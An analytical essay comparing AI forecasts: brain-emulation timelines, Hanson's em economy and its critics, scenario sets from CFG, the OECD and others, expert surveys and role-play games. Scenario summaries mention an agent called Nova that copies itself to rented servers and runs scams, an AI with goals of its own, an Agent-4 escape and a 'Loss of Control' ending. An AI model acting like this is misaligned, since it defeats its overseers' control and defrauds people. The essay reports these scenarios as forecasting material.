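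A more serious result came in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that researchers at the Janelia Research Campus linked the fly's wiring to a detailed model of its body, including 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn. This is better evidence than lifelike movement alone, because the model matched activity inside the animal and responded correctly to an intervention.

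Schons estimates that a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a fish larva's, could arrive in three to eight years. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same range for both animals in May 2026, but one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two forecasts aren't independent.

If that succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the first human emulation as late as the 2090s. It would be a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, and copying a particular person would take longer.

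### Will emulation or superintelligence come first?

These dates are much later than the AI forecasters' latest medians for the automated coder, which range from late 2027 to early 2030. Even if governments followed the *AI 2040* plan and delayed superintelligence until 2040, human emulation would not be ready by then on Schons's optimistic schedule.

AI might speed up emulation too, but Schons doubts it would do so enough for emulation to arrive first. The work involves dozens of steps that must happen in sequence, many of which depend on chemistry and living tissue. An AI that could get around all these obstacles might already be close to superintelligence, in which case advanced AI would have arrived before emulation anyway.

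A 2023 plan from the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, called for 20 electron microscopes to image a mouse brain over about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one with the same machines would take about 240,000 microscope-years. Newer methods, which expand the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, might cut this to the tens of thousands. A project would still have to build the microscopes and prepare more than a million blocks of tissue.

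Learning may be even harder to emulate. A model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but a person changes from day to day. The rules for those changes involve proteins and gene activity. Researchers can't follow the same synapses throughout an intact brain for days, because imaging them at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue. Drugs and lack of sleep can alter how people learn and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person permanently on medication.

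If superintelligence arrived tomorrow and immediately began working on emulation, neurons grown for experiments would still need one to three months to mature. Since a scan destroys the brain, researchers would want to see a mouse emulation work before they scanned a person. The process might take six months if everything succeeded the first time and funding were unlimited, but more than a year seems more likely.

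As things stand, superintelligence is much more likely to arrive before brain emulation. The order could be reversed if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it for several decades. More money for emulation would help, since fewer than 500 people work on it directly. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted that money speeds up scanning and computing more easily than scientific understanding. Attempts to emulate small animals have stalled for lack of that understanding.

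### Engineering tests and company preferences

The automated coder milestone depends on whether a company would rather give up its human software engineers or its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer from surveys and experiments. The answer could also change even if the AI didn't, for instance if engineers' wages rose. But the definition directly concerns what people want to know, which is whether AI has become more valuable to the company than its programmers.

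The test with the trained animal is easier to check. A laboratory could teach flies to avoid a smell, scan them, and see whether their emulations avoid it too and emulations of untrained flies don't. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment. But passing this test might have no economic effect, and it wouldn't show how soon a human emulation could do a job. The roadmap includes a criterion closer to this, the ability to fill a human social role, but it is in the group of criteria that Sandberg and Bostrom set aside.

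Engineering tests also make it possible to see earlier that a forecast is going wrong. Anyone who expected human emulation by 2040 could have noticed in 2025 that the worm emulation still wasn't finished. The AI forecasters have to rely on substitute measures such as time horizons and coding uplift, and they disagree about what value of either would amount to an automated coder.

The order of the steps toward emulation is also a prediction that could prove wrong, whereas the order of the main AI milestones follows from their definitions. A fly could be emulated before a worm, and Schons now thinks that a fish or a fly will probably be first. Sandberg and Bostrom had drawn the worm as the first step but allowed that a more complex invertebrate might be emulated sooner.

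## Robin Hanson's scenario of a society of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson has spent decades working out what would follow if brain emulation arrived before other human-level AI, though the other kinds will probably come first. Hanson made the main argument in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, and expanded it in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about the work, cities and relationships of brain emulations, which Hanson calls "ems". In both, Hanson assumes that this one technology has arrived, changes as little else as possible, and asks what economics and other existing sciences imply. Neither text narrates events month by month, as *AI 2027* does.

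### One new technology

In the 1994 essay, Hanson complained that most visions of the future fade into a "fog of possibilities" because so much else may change first. Emulation seemed to him an exception because its main consequences would be similar whatever happened before it.

Like Sandberg and Bostrom after him, Hanson supposes that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. Because they lack that understanding, they can't write a human-level AI from scratch, so employers still need human minds. They also can't redesign the copies much, so ems keep human motives and weaknesses, and research on people still applies to them.

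Scott Alexander quotes a typical inference from Hanson's book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Mental fatigue lowers people's performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores it by about 1% a minute, so people need about one minute of rest for every ten minutes of work. Hanson concludes that ems would spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks and that many of their tasks would last about an hour.

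Hanson expected the book to be a useful guide to at least 30% of the futures in which its key assumptions hold, and to at least 5% of all futures. (Alexander quotes the second figure as 10% in his review.) If the book is useless whenever its assumptions fail, the 5% and 30% figures imply about a one-in-six chance that the assumptions hold.

### How copying drives down wages

The 1994 essay explains the central step with an emulated contract lawyer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that running an em costs $2,000, and that this lawyer would consider life worth living on $3,000. Someone offers to lend the money for a copy. The copy could easily repay the loan, so the lawyer accepts, and later accepts another offer. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, but copying continues until the wage is close to $3,000.

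Most emulated lawyers might find this appalling and refuse. Their refusal would have little effect, because copies of a few willing lawyers could supply the whole market. This assumes there were enough willing lawyers that they couldn't agree to keep wages high. Most contract lawyers would then be copies of whoever accepted the lowest pay for the same work.

The same thing would happen in other trades, and Hanson thought "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all jobs. This would be most likely if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing em, or if the earliest ems ran fast enough to build a long lead in experience. Delaying emulation would make the inequality worse, because computers would be cheaper by the time it arrived.

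Values would change too. Ems who disliked being copied would become a smaller share of the population, and eventually so would those who made copies that couldn't earn enough to support themselves. Hanson expected selection to favour ems who saw the deletion of a short-lived copy as no worse than being too drunk at a party to remember it.

### Fast minds and a fast economy

An em's speed depends on its hardware. The 1994 essay describes an em with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks and moves about 260 times as fast as a human. Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, describes ems running up to a thousand times as fast as humans. At that speed, a calendar month feels like 83 years and an hour's flight like six weeks, so ems would rarely travel between cities.

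The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Factories can make new machines quickly, but a new worker takes about two decades to grow up and train. If factories could make workers as well, the economy could grow much faster.

Hanson estimated the growth rate of an emulation economy in two ways. First, today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to produce machines worth as much as the ones they contain. Second, the growth rate rose more than fiftyfold with the change from foraging to farming, and again with the change to industry. Another fiftyfold rise would cut the doubling time to 3.6 months, while Hanson's own comparison with the earlier jumps gave between a week and a month. For the rest of the book he assumed a doubling time of one month, which would make the economy 4,096 times as large after a year.

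Humans could no longer earn a living by working, but they would start out owning nearly everything. If their investments grew as fast as the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with a salary and no savings would get none of these gains, so Hanson advised readers in 1994 to put money into mutual funds and property.

### An era of a year or two

Hanson places the change in a series with three earlier transitions, which MIT IDE lists as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The em era would be very short by comparison:

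| Phase | Who does most of the paid work | Economy doubles every | Calendar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Humans, with better and better tools | 15 years | Perhaps a century from 2016 |
| During | Copies of a few emulated people | About a month | A year or two |
| After | Perhaps other AI, or heavily redesigned minds | No estimate | No estimate |

Early in the era, ems would replace programmers before janitors, whose work requires a body. These early ems would work mostly with humans, on equipment built for human speeds, so faster hardware would rarely be worth the price. Once ems worked mainly with one another, whole communities could switch to higher speeds. The era would end when somebody built human-level AI by other means or learned to redesign emulated minds thoroughly, and Hanson did not try to predict much beyond that.

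On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated that ordinary AI research, at its past pace, would need about three more centuries to reach human level, or twenty doublings of the economy. If emulation arrived halfway through, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months in an economy that doubled every month. If half of the growth came from making more ems instead of from new ideas, the same progress would take twenty doublings, or twenty months. Either period would span many lifetimes for ems whose careers fit within a single doubling.

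Some critics thought the era would last only hours, because a million brilliant ems running at a million times human speed would quickly invent a better AI. Hanson replied that these ems would cost as much to run as a trillion ems running at human speed, which the economy could not afford until late in the era. Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns. In some fields, progress has grown roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many would produce only ten times the progress.

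These calculations give a length and an order but no starting date. Hanson guessed that emulation would arrive within about a century, but he wrote that his argument would hold even if it took many centuries, as long as other human-level AI took longer.

### Which would come first?

Hanson's case for that order rested largely on informal conversations. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past 20 years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human level. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

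Alexander objected that Hanson held forecasts of AI to a stricter standard of evidence than forecasts of emulation. Hanson had set aside surveys in which hundreds of AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, yet accepted a date for emulation from a few enthusiastic futurists without asking any neuroscientists. Alexander also pointed out that engineers usually get a machine to work long before they can copy the biology, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which did not flap its wings.

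Events so far support Alexander's view. Belkin observes in *Lena, or the road not taken* that machine learning has led to digital intelligence while brain measurement has not. Current forecasts also put automated coding well before human emulation.

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave an argument that depends less on which technology comes first. Computers have been taking over mental work partly because their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Emulation would put human minds on the same hardware, so ems might win back many of the jobs that humans had lost. Old technologies often survive beside new ones when their uses are varied enough, as wood has beside steel, and mental work is extremely varied. Hanson thought the scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of the world's income, and he raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be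 a useful guide from 5% to 80%.

The argument for this very large increase has little direct evidence behind it. It requires other AI to still be worse than people, or more expensive, at a good share of jobs when emulation arrives. Hanson expects this because he thinks AI will improve through many small advances rather than through one team suddenly inventing a general AI. But if emulation is decades late, gradual progress could also let AI take over the remaining jobs. An AI that matched the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would leave ems only the work they could do more cheaply.

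Hanson also argues that the next big advances might come very late. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he says that the world's population may peak in about thirty years and that innovation would then "grind to a halt", perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives before the decline goes too far.

### How far can present economics reach?

Alexander accepted most of what Hanson derived about early em society but found the level of detail strange, including two pages on how ems might swear. He also distrusted Hanson's habit of assuming that competition will make institutions efficient. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins used similar reasoning to predict that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

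The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, disputed the growth estimate. He argued on Econlib (2016) that zoning laws, scarce resources and any task that ems did badly would slow everything down, and that it would be amazing if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, that doubling the economy every month would mean overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, and that the chance of this was one in a million even if ems arrive.

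One in a million seems far too low for something with loosely similar precedents. But two earlier jumps are a very small sample, and a machine shop that can replace its own machines in a month still needs land, metal and permission to build. Much of Hanson's scenario doesn't depend on the exact growth rate. If the economy doubled once a year, the lawyers' wages would still fall, but ten doublings would take ten years. If it doubled every seven and a half years, Caplan's upper limit, ten doublings would take 75 years. The era's length in calendar time is therefore one of the least secure parts of the scenario.

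High speeds also weaken Hanson's hope that ems would leave humans and their property alone. Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. Over a hundred generations, which might pass in a few calendar years or less, the chance that at least one would seize it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" for the year or two of the em era.

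### Would the workers still be like people?

Caplan's other main objection was that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people they could find. Caplan (2016) argued that most humans would feel little sympathy for ems, so the law would not protect them. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they achieved, and then torture any other copy that did less. Past slave owners knew less precisely what each slave could do, so those who set harsh quotas often punished people who could not have met them.

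Hanson answered in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias that surveys research on slavery. Even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority of the population, and about 0.3% of people worldwide are slaves today. Owners relied on pain and close control mainly for work such as rowing or picking cotton. In complex jobs, they often gave slaves more freedom and let them keep some earnings. Docile people also tend to be neurotic, which makes them less productive. And since the first scans would destroy the brain, people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment afterwards.

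Caplan's best counterexample was the Soviet nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. Alexander thought that employers might not need threats. They could give ems the equivalent of a stimulant that acts on only one part of the brain, or take control of their reward centres, until the ems would not fall in love. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that breaks, daydreaming and friendships help people work well. A wandering mind, for example, may notice a problem that someone concentrating on the task would miss.

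Hanson has better evidence about how people work now, but no past employer could test a drug on a thousand copies of one worker and restore the original whenever the test went wrong. In his 1994 essay, Hanson anticipated such experiments and expected somebody to use them if they worked, though he suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary. His argument about the lawyers also helps his critics, because if copies of one willing lawyer can fill a profession, so can copies of one successfully altered em. Hanson similarly conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector.

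### Testing a scenario before its condition comes true

Nobody can check the whole scenario until ems exist, and if they never do, it will never be right or wrong. Hanson proposed judging the book by how well it applies standard academic theories to its assumptions. Caplan tried this on five random pages from three of the book's six sections, and thought about 80% of the claims he picked out were wrong.

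In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations: two that he thought Caplan had misread, one where they differed only over the use of a word, and one that Caplan had said he couldn't judge. Hanson counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, and without them Caplan would have disputed only about 32%. Such an audit tests a forecast's reasoning rather than its accuracy, but this one showed how many of the book's details depend on one assumption about personality.

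Researchers can also test the scenario's inputs now by measuring how quickly workers tire, how much progress extra researchers bring, and how long a factory takes to reproduce its own equipment. A wrong number would undermine the conclusions that rely on it, whether or not anyone ever emulates a brain.

Hanson offered to bet at even odds that ems will earn more than some share of world income, and that the book will be a useful guide to that world, within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker. He left the share and the number of doublings open, and the two sides would also have to agree on who judges whether the book is useful.

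Ordinary AI could test the economic argument sooner, because companies can copy it cheaply too. If AI took over most paid work and the economy still doubled only every ten or fifteen years, Hanson's growth estimate for ems would look much too high, whereas the bottlenecks Caplan describes would look much weaker if the economy began to double every year. Neither result would show whether ems would keep their human personalities.

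## Sets of alternative futures, plans and role-play exercises

Hanson worked out one kind of future in depth, and *AI 2027* tells one story that divides near its end. Its two endings share everything that happens up to October 2027. AI automates coding that spring, China steals a leading model, and the best American AI turns out to have goals of its own. A reader who doubts any of these events learns little by comparing the endings. The stories in a set of scenarios start from different assumptions. AI progress may stop in one and speed up in another, and a government can ask whether the same policy would work in both.

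The simplest way to build a set is to choose two uncertainties and write a future for each combination of their outcomes. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) combines how far AI advances with how ready workers are for it, which gives four futures for 2030. This method is quick, but Pierre Wack's team at Shell got little from four futures built the same way. It also leaves out any third uncertainty, such as a war over Taiwan.

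### From 512 combinations to five stories

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 conditions that might change important decisions about AI. They set aside conditions such as a public backlash, which mostly acts through other factors, and job losses, which mostly follow from other factors. Nine yes-or-no conditions remained, most with a definite threshold. For example, there is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others.

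Nine such conditions can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The Centre for Future Generations describes four kinds of combination that the team discarded:

| Discarded combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| AI hasn't automated AI research, and nobody can align very capable AI | Alignment matters less if AI stays weaker |
| AI hasn't automated AI research, but America and China are in an all-out AI race | Governments would probably not see AI as urgent enough |
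| One developer leads by a year, America leads China by less than a year, and there is no treaty | A company that far ahead would put its country equally far ahead |
| Powerful models are free to download, and nobody misuses them on a large scale | Misuse matters more for policy |

The first two rows reduce the 512 combinations to 320, the third to 280, and the fourth to 210. The team then grouped these into about ten narratives by asking which differences would matter to a policymaker. This grouping depended on the team's judgement and removed far more detail than the rules did.

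The fourth row also shows why readers shouldn't estimate probabilities by counting the stories, since a future missing from the set may still be quite likely. The team left out a future with harmless open models "not because it is unlikely", but because it gives policymakers less to prepare for.

The ten narratives became five scenarios with two endings each. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) arranged the scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the best systems is. These two axes help readers compare the finished scenarios but weren't used to create them, and the team admits that it never defined the axes precisely.

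| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out, and larger models bring smaller gains | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies control capable AI agents that still need supervision | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | An AI escapes, and frightened governments start to cooperate | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
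| Arms Race | America and China back rival national efforts | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

The committee in *AI 2027* chooses between the scenario's two endings, but the fork in Plateau depends on whether a training run works. The leading AI company starts one last enormous run in 2027, using five times as much computing power as any public model. In one ending the new model disappoints, investors leave, and people carry on using the AI they have. In the other it works, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. A government can't decide which of these happens, so it can only prepare for both.

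In Diplomacy, researchers publish alarming results about AI behaviour in 2026, and politicians mostly ignore them. In late 2027 an AI agent called Nova, which a user has told to make money quickly, copies itself to rented servers and earns about $140,000 from scams before anyone stops it. Governments hold a serious summit only after this. Özcan and colleagues could be wrong about every date and still be right that politicians will respond to a small, visible accident after ignoring a larger body of research.

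Some of the nine conditions can now be checked against events. Plateau has progress flattening by late 2026, which did not happen. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported continued fast gains. CFG's condition for automated AI research is that the whole process becomes three times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3), and that AI's help probably accounted for most of the increase. Only the top of that range would meet CFG's condition. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in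 October 2026* (2026).

### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a simpler set in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, varied only the speed of progress. They started from METR's 50% time horizons. For software tasks they took a horizon of 137 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of seven months, then bent the trend in different ways:

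| Scenario | Assumption about doublings | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more, then none | 4 hours | The speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress Slows | Each takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress Continues | Each takes seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress Accelerates | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | The cost of DNA sequencing |

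In Progress Continues, there is time for eight doublings, which turn 137 minutes into about 35,000 (137 × 2⁸). That equals 24 days only if work continues around the clock. For a person working 40 hours a week, it is more than 14 weeks.

The *AI 2027* forecasters also used the 10% in the last row for their faster curve, and Hobbs and colleagues call the figure relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the fastest scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 if the doubling time stayed constant. Varying this one assumption about the curve's shape therefore moves the date by ten years, much as it did in the AI Futures Project's models.

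Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours by November 2026. On the assumptions in the table, models reach 27 hours in late 2027 in Progress Continues and in the summer of 2027 in Progress Accelerates. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to new and harder tasks, but on this measure AI is ahead of even the fastest of the four scenarios.

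Software is a favourable measure, though, and an AI could pass the software test years early but still fall short of the Progress Accelerates scenario. The OECD also scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, including creativity, social interaction and handling objects, where 5 is roughly human level. AI scored 2 or 3 on all nine in late 2024, and the scenario requires a 5 on seven of them by 2030.

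Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios. I think this conclusion is reasonable but hard to use, because the scenarios range from AI much like that of 2025 to AI that beats people at nearly everything, and almost no outcome by 2030 could prove the whole set wrong. The expert interviews are more informative. Most of the experts expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although they had little confidence in their predictions.

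The sets are also less independent than they look. CFG lists Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*, as well as Hobbs and Docherty, among the people who gave feedback. If all three projects treat automated AI research as the main uncertainty, that may partly be because these people talked to one another.

### Putting probabilities on slow, moderate and rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute did attach probabilities to its scenarios. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. One early question described three scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant. With rapid progress, it outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and writes prize-worthy novels. Moderate progress is in between.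 The institute reported in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

Critics soon noticed two problems. First, the question was about which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covers worlds where AI improves much less than the slow scenario describes. The institute agreed to correct this in its report. Second, the panel estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and never directly gave probabilities for the scenarios.

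The vote share a forecaster expects for an outcome can be very different from the probability they give it. Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it slow and another quarter to call it rapid. A second forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous, with a 25% chance that it chooses "slow", 50% "moderate" and 25% "rapid". Both would answer 25, 50 and 25, although only the second is unsure how fast AI will improve. The 23% is therefore weak evidence that experts see about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress.

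Averages also hide how much the experts differ. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts explained about half of the variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty explained the rest, so a policymaker who knew which expert was right would still face a lot of uncertainty.

The panel's later answers are easier to interpret. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happens. Together these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, a far slower timeline than any the *AI 2027* team expects.

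But the same survey gives reason to doubt the experts' sense of pace. They predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the growth that experts expected in eight months had happened within three weeks. One new model can cause a jump like that, so it doesn't refute a forecast for 2050, but it makes the forecasts of slower progress harder to trust.

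### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, wrote an argument rather than a dated story in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI will change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and that this will take decades because, after something is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work.

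Electric motors are their best example. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned factories around small motors on individual machines. Better motors alone couldn't have sped this up much, because the delay came from the buildings and people's habits.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes do the most harm. They describe a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital that has had this experience will test the next product slowly, however advanced it is. Driverless cars similarly took many years because their developers had to find rare dangers on real roads.

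They are also sceptical about superintelligence. They think the best people may already be close to the limit in tasks such as predicting elections, where so much depends on chance that an AI can't do much better by thinking harder. People can restrict what an AI is allowed to do, monitor it and keep the power to switch it off, so safety doesn't have to depend entirely on the AI having good goals.

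This account is convincing for hospitals and factories, but it is weaker against the mechanism in *AI 2027*, where the fastest changes happen inside one company, OpenBrain. The company uses its AI to improve its AI, which requires no customers, regulatory approval or new buildings except datacentres. Slow adoption elsewhere would then do little to delay superintelligence, although it might delay the robot economy that follows.

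Evidence from late 2026 partly supports each side. METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic suggests that the loop inside companies has begun. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful, a result that did not surprise Kapoor. If designing good experiments stays this difficult for AI, the loop will slow at the stage the AI Futures Project calls research taste.

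In late 2025, authors from both sides published a list of what they agreed on. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, but agreed that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies deployed it soon. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They also agreed that AI should not yet control critical systems and that governments need to know much more about what happens inside AI companies. They therefore disagree mostly about whether strong AGI will come soon, and much less about what it would mean.

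### A plan in the form of a story

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by banning runaway self-improvement and checking each other's compliance. Researchers spend the extra decade on alignment, while governments spread access to the technology so that no small group controls it.

Even the slow version is fast by ordinary standards. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions an economy that roughly doubles every year and an America where only 8% of people do paid work by the mid-2030s. This scenario is meant to be cautious, but Narayanan and Kapoor would consider such a decade an upheaval.

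Writing a plan as a story tests whether its steps can follow one another. A policy paper can recommend "a verified treaty" in a sentence, but a story must also describe the months before inspectors arrive and explain why the Chinese government would admit them. In Plan A, every country except America acts in its own interests, so a plan that depended on everyone's goodwill would fail in the story.

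Scenarios also help in comparing plans. One proposal, more drastic than Plan A, would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips altogether. If somebody hid 100,000 chips under Plan A, they would gain little, because the legal projects would be so much larger. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same hidden project might become the most powerful in the world. This difference is easier to notice when writing out what happens the following year than when listing policies.

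Plan A gives no probability that the two governments will sign a deal, and a coherent plan can still be very unlikely to happen. Its default date of 2030 for superintelligence, though, is an ordinary prediction. If there is no deal and 2030 passes without superintelligence, Plan A will have underestimated how much time there was.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), contains five scenarios built from six uncertainties. It deliberately leaves out new policies, so an official can try the same policy in all five. Plan A tests one policy much more thoroughly, but in only one scenario. A treaty that works in that scenario might be unnecessary in CFG's Plateau scenario and might come too late in its Arms Race scenario.

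### What happens when people play the parts

All these writers have to guess how governments and companies would respond to one another, whereas in role-play different people make those decisions. Avin surveyed such methods in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* and concluded that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that the right tools can widen the range of futures people consider.

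Shahar Avin also helped create Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the leaders of countries and AI companies. The teams decide what to research, negotiate with one another, and make public and secret moves. Facilitators control the rest of the game world and use rules and dice to determine which technologies arrive and whether risky actions succeed. In 2024 Avin and three colleagues described what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years.

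Races between the teams made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was very important because a rival could steal a team's lead, and sudden crises often changed the course of a game. Company and government players from the same country also wanted different things, which writers can easily forget when they treat "America" as one character. These are the impressions of facilitators who helped design the game, so they are more useful as a list of possible problems than as estimates of how often each would happen.

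The best evidence that role-play can predict anything comes from ordinary human conflicts. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, gave people disguised descriptions of real disputes, including a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by Dutch artists, and asked them to choose the outcome from a short list. In a 2002 study of six conflicts, students using their own judgement were right 28% of the time and game theorists were right 37% of the time. When groups of students acted out the disputes and their decisions were used as forecasts, the forecasts were right 64% of the time.

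Experts on conflict did only slightly better than guessing when they forecast without any special method. Green and J. Scott Armstrong found in 2007 that these experts were right in 32% of their forecasts for eight disputes, compared with the 28% expected from guessing.

In a later experiment, Green and Armstrong asked people to think carefully about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, but not to act it out. Novices were right 33% of the time and experts 31%, again close to guessing. Groups that role-played the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. A scenario author who only imagines what Beijing would do next is using the method that did little better than guessing. Green and Armstrong argue that a conflict goes through too many rounds of action and reaction for one person to follow in their head.

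Green's results support the *AI 2027* team's decision to run its own tabletop exercises, but they only partly apply to games about AI. Green's players chose from a few possible outcomes and played people whose motives a student could understand. Nobody knows how to play a superintelligence, and a person who tries will give it human ideas. I would trust a game more to predict whether a president would accept a treaty than whether Agent-4 would try to escape.

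Games are also poor evidence about when AI advances will happen. In Intelligence Rising, the organisers' rules determine how quickly technology can advance, and the *AI 2027* exercise starts after AI has automated coding. If players reach superintelligence in the third hour, the timing mostly reflects the rules, although the players decide what to do with the time they have.

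## Experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement

A tabletop exercise has about a dozen players, while a published scenario can have a million readers. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how reading or inventing a story about the future changes what people expect. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. Some judged how likely an event was in 1983, while others judged the same event together with a possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman had put similar questions to 245 Canadian students that April:

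| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | America and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

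The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few very large answers. The forecasters judged an invasion together with a break in relations to be over three times as likely as a break in relations. Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more likely than either one of them.

Each person saw only one version of a question. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these experiments, points out that nobody could therefore have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". It also follows that no individual forecaster judged the invasion and suspension together more likely than the suspension alone. Those who saw only the suspension had to think of a cause themselves, and many may not have thought of Poland. If they had then read the story, they should have raised their estimate for the suspension itself, since that covers every possible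 cause. A story can usefully remind forecasters of a cause they had overlooked, but it is a mistake to judge an event with a particular cause more likely than the event itself.

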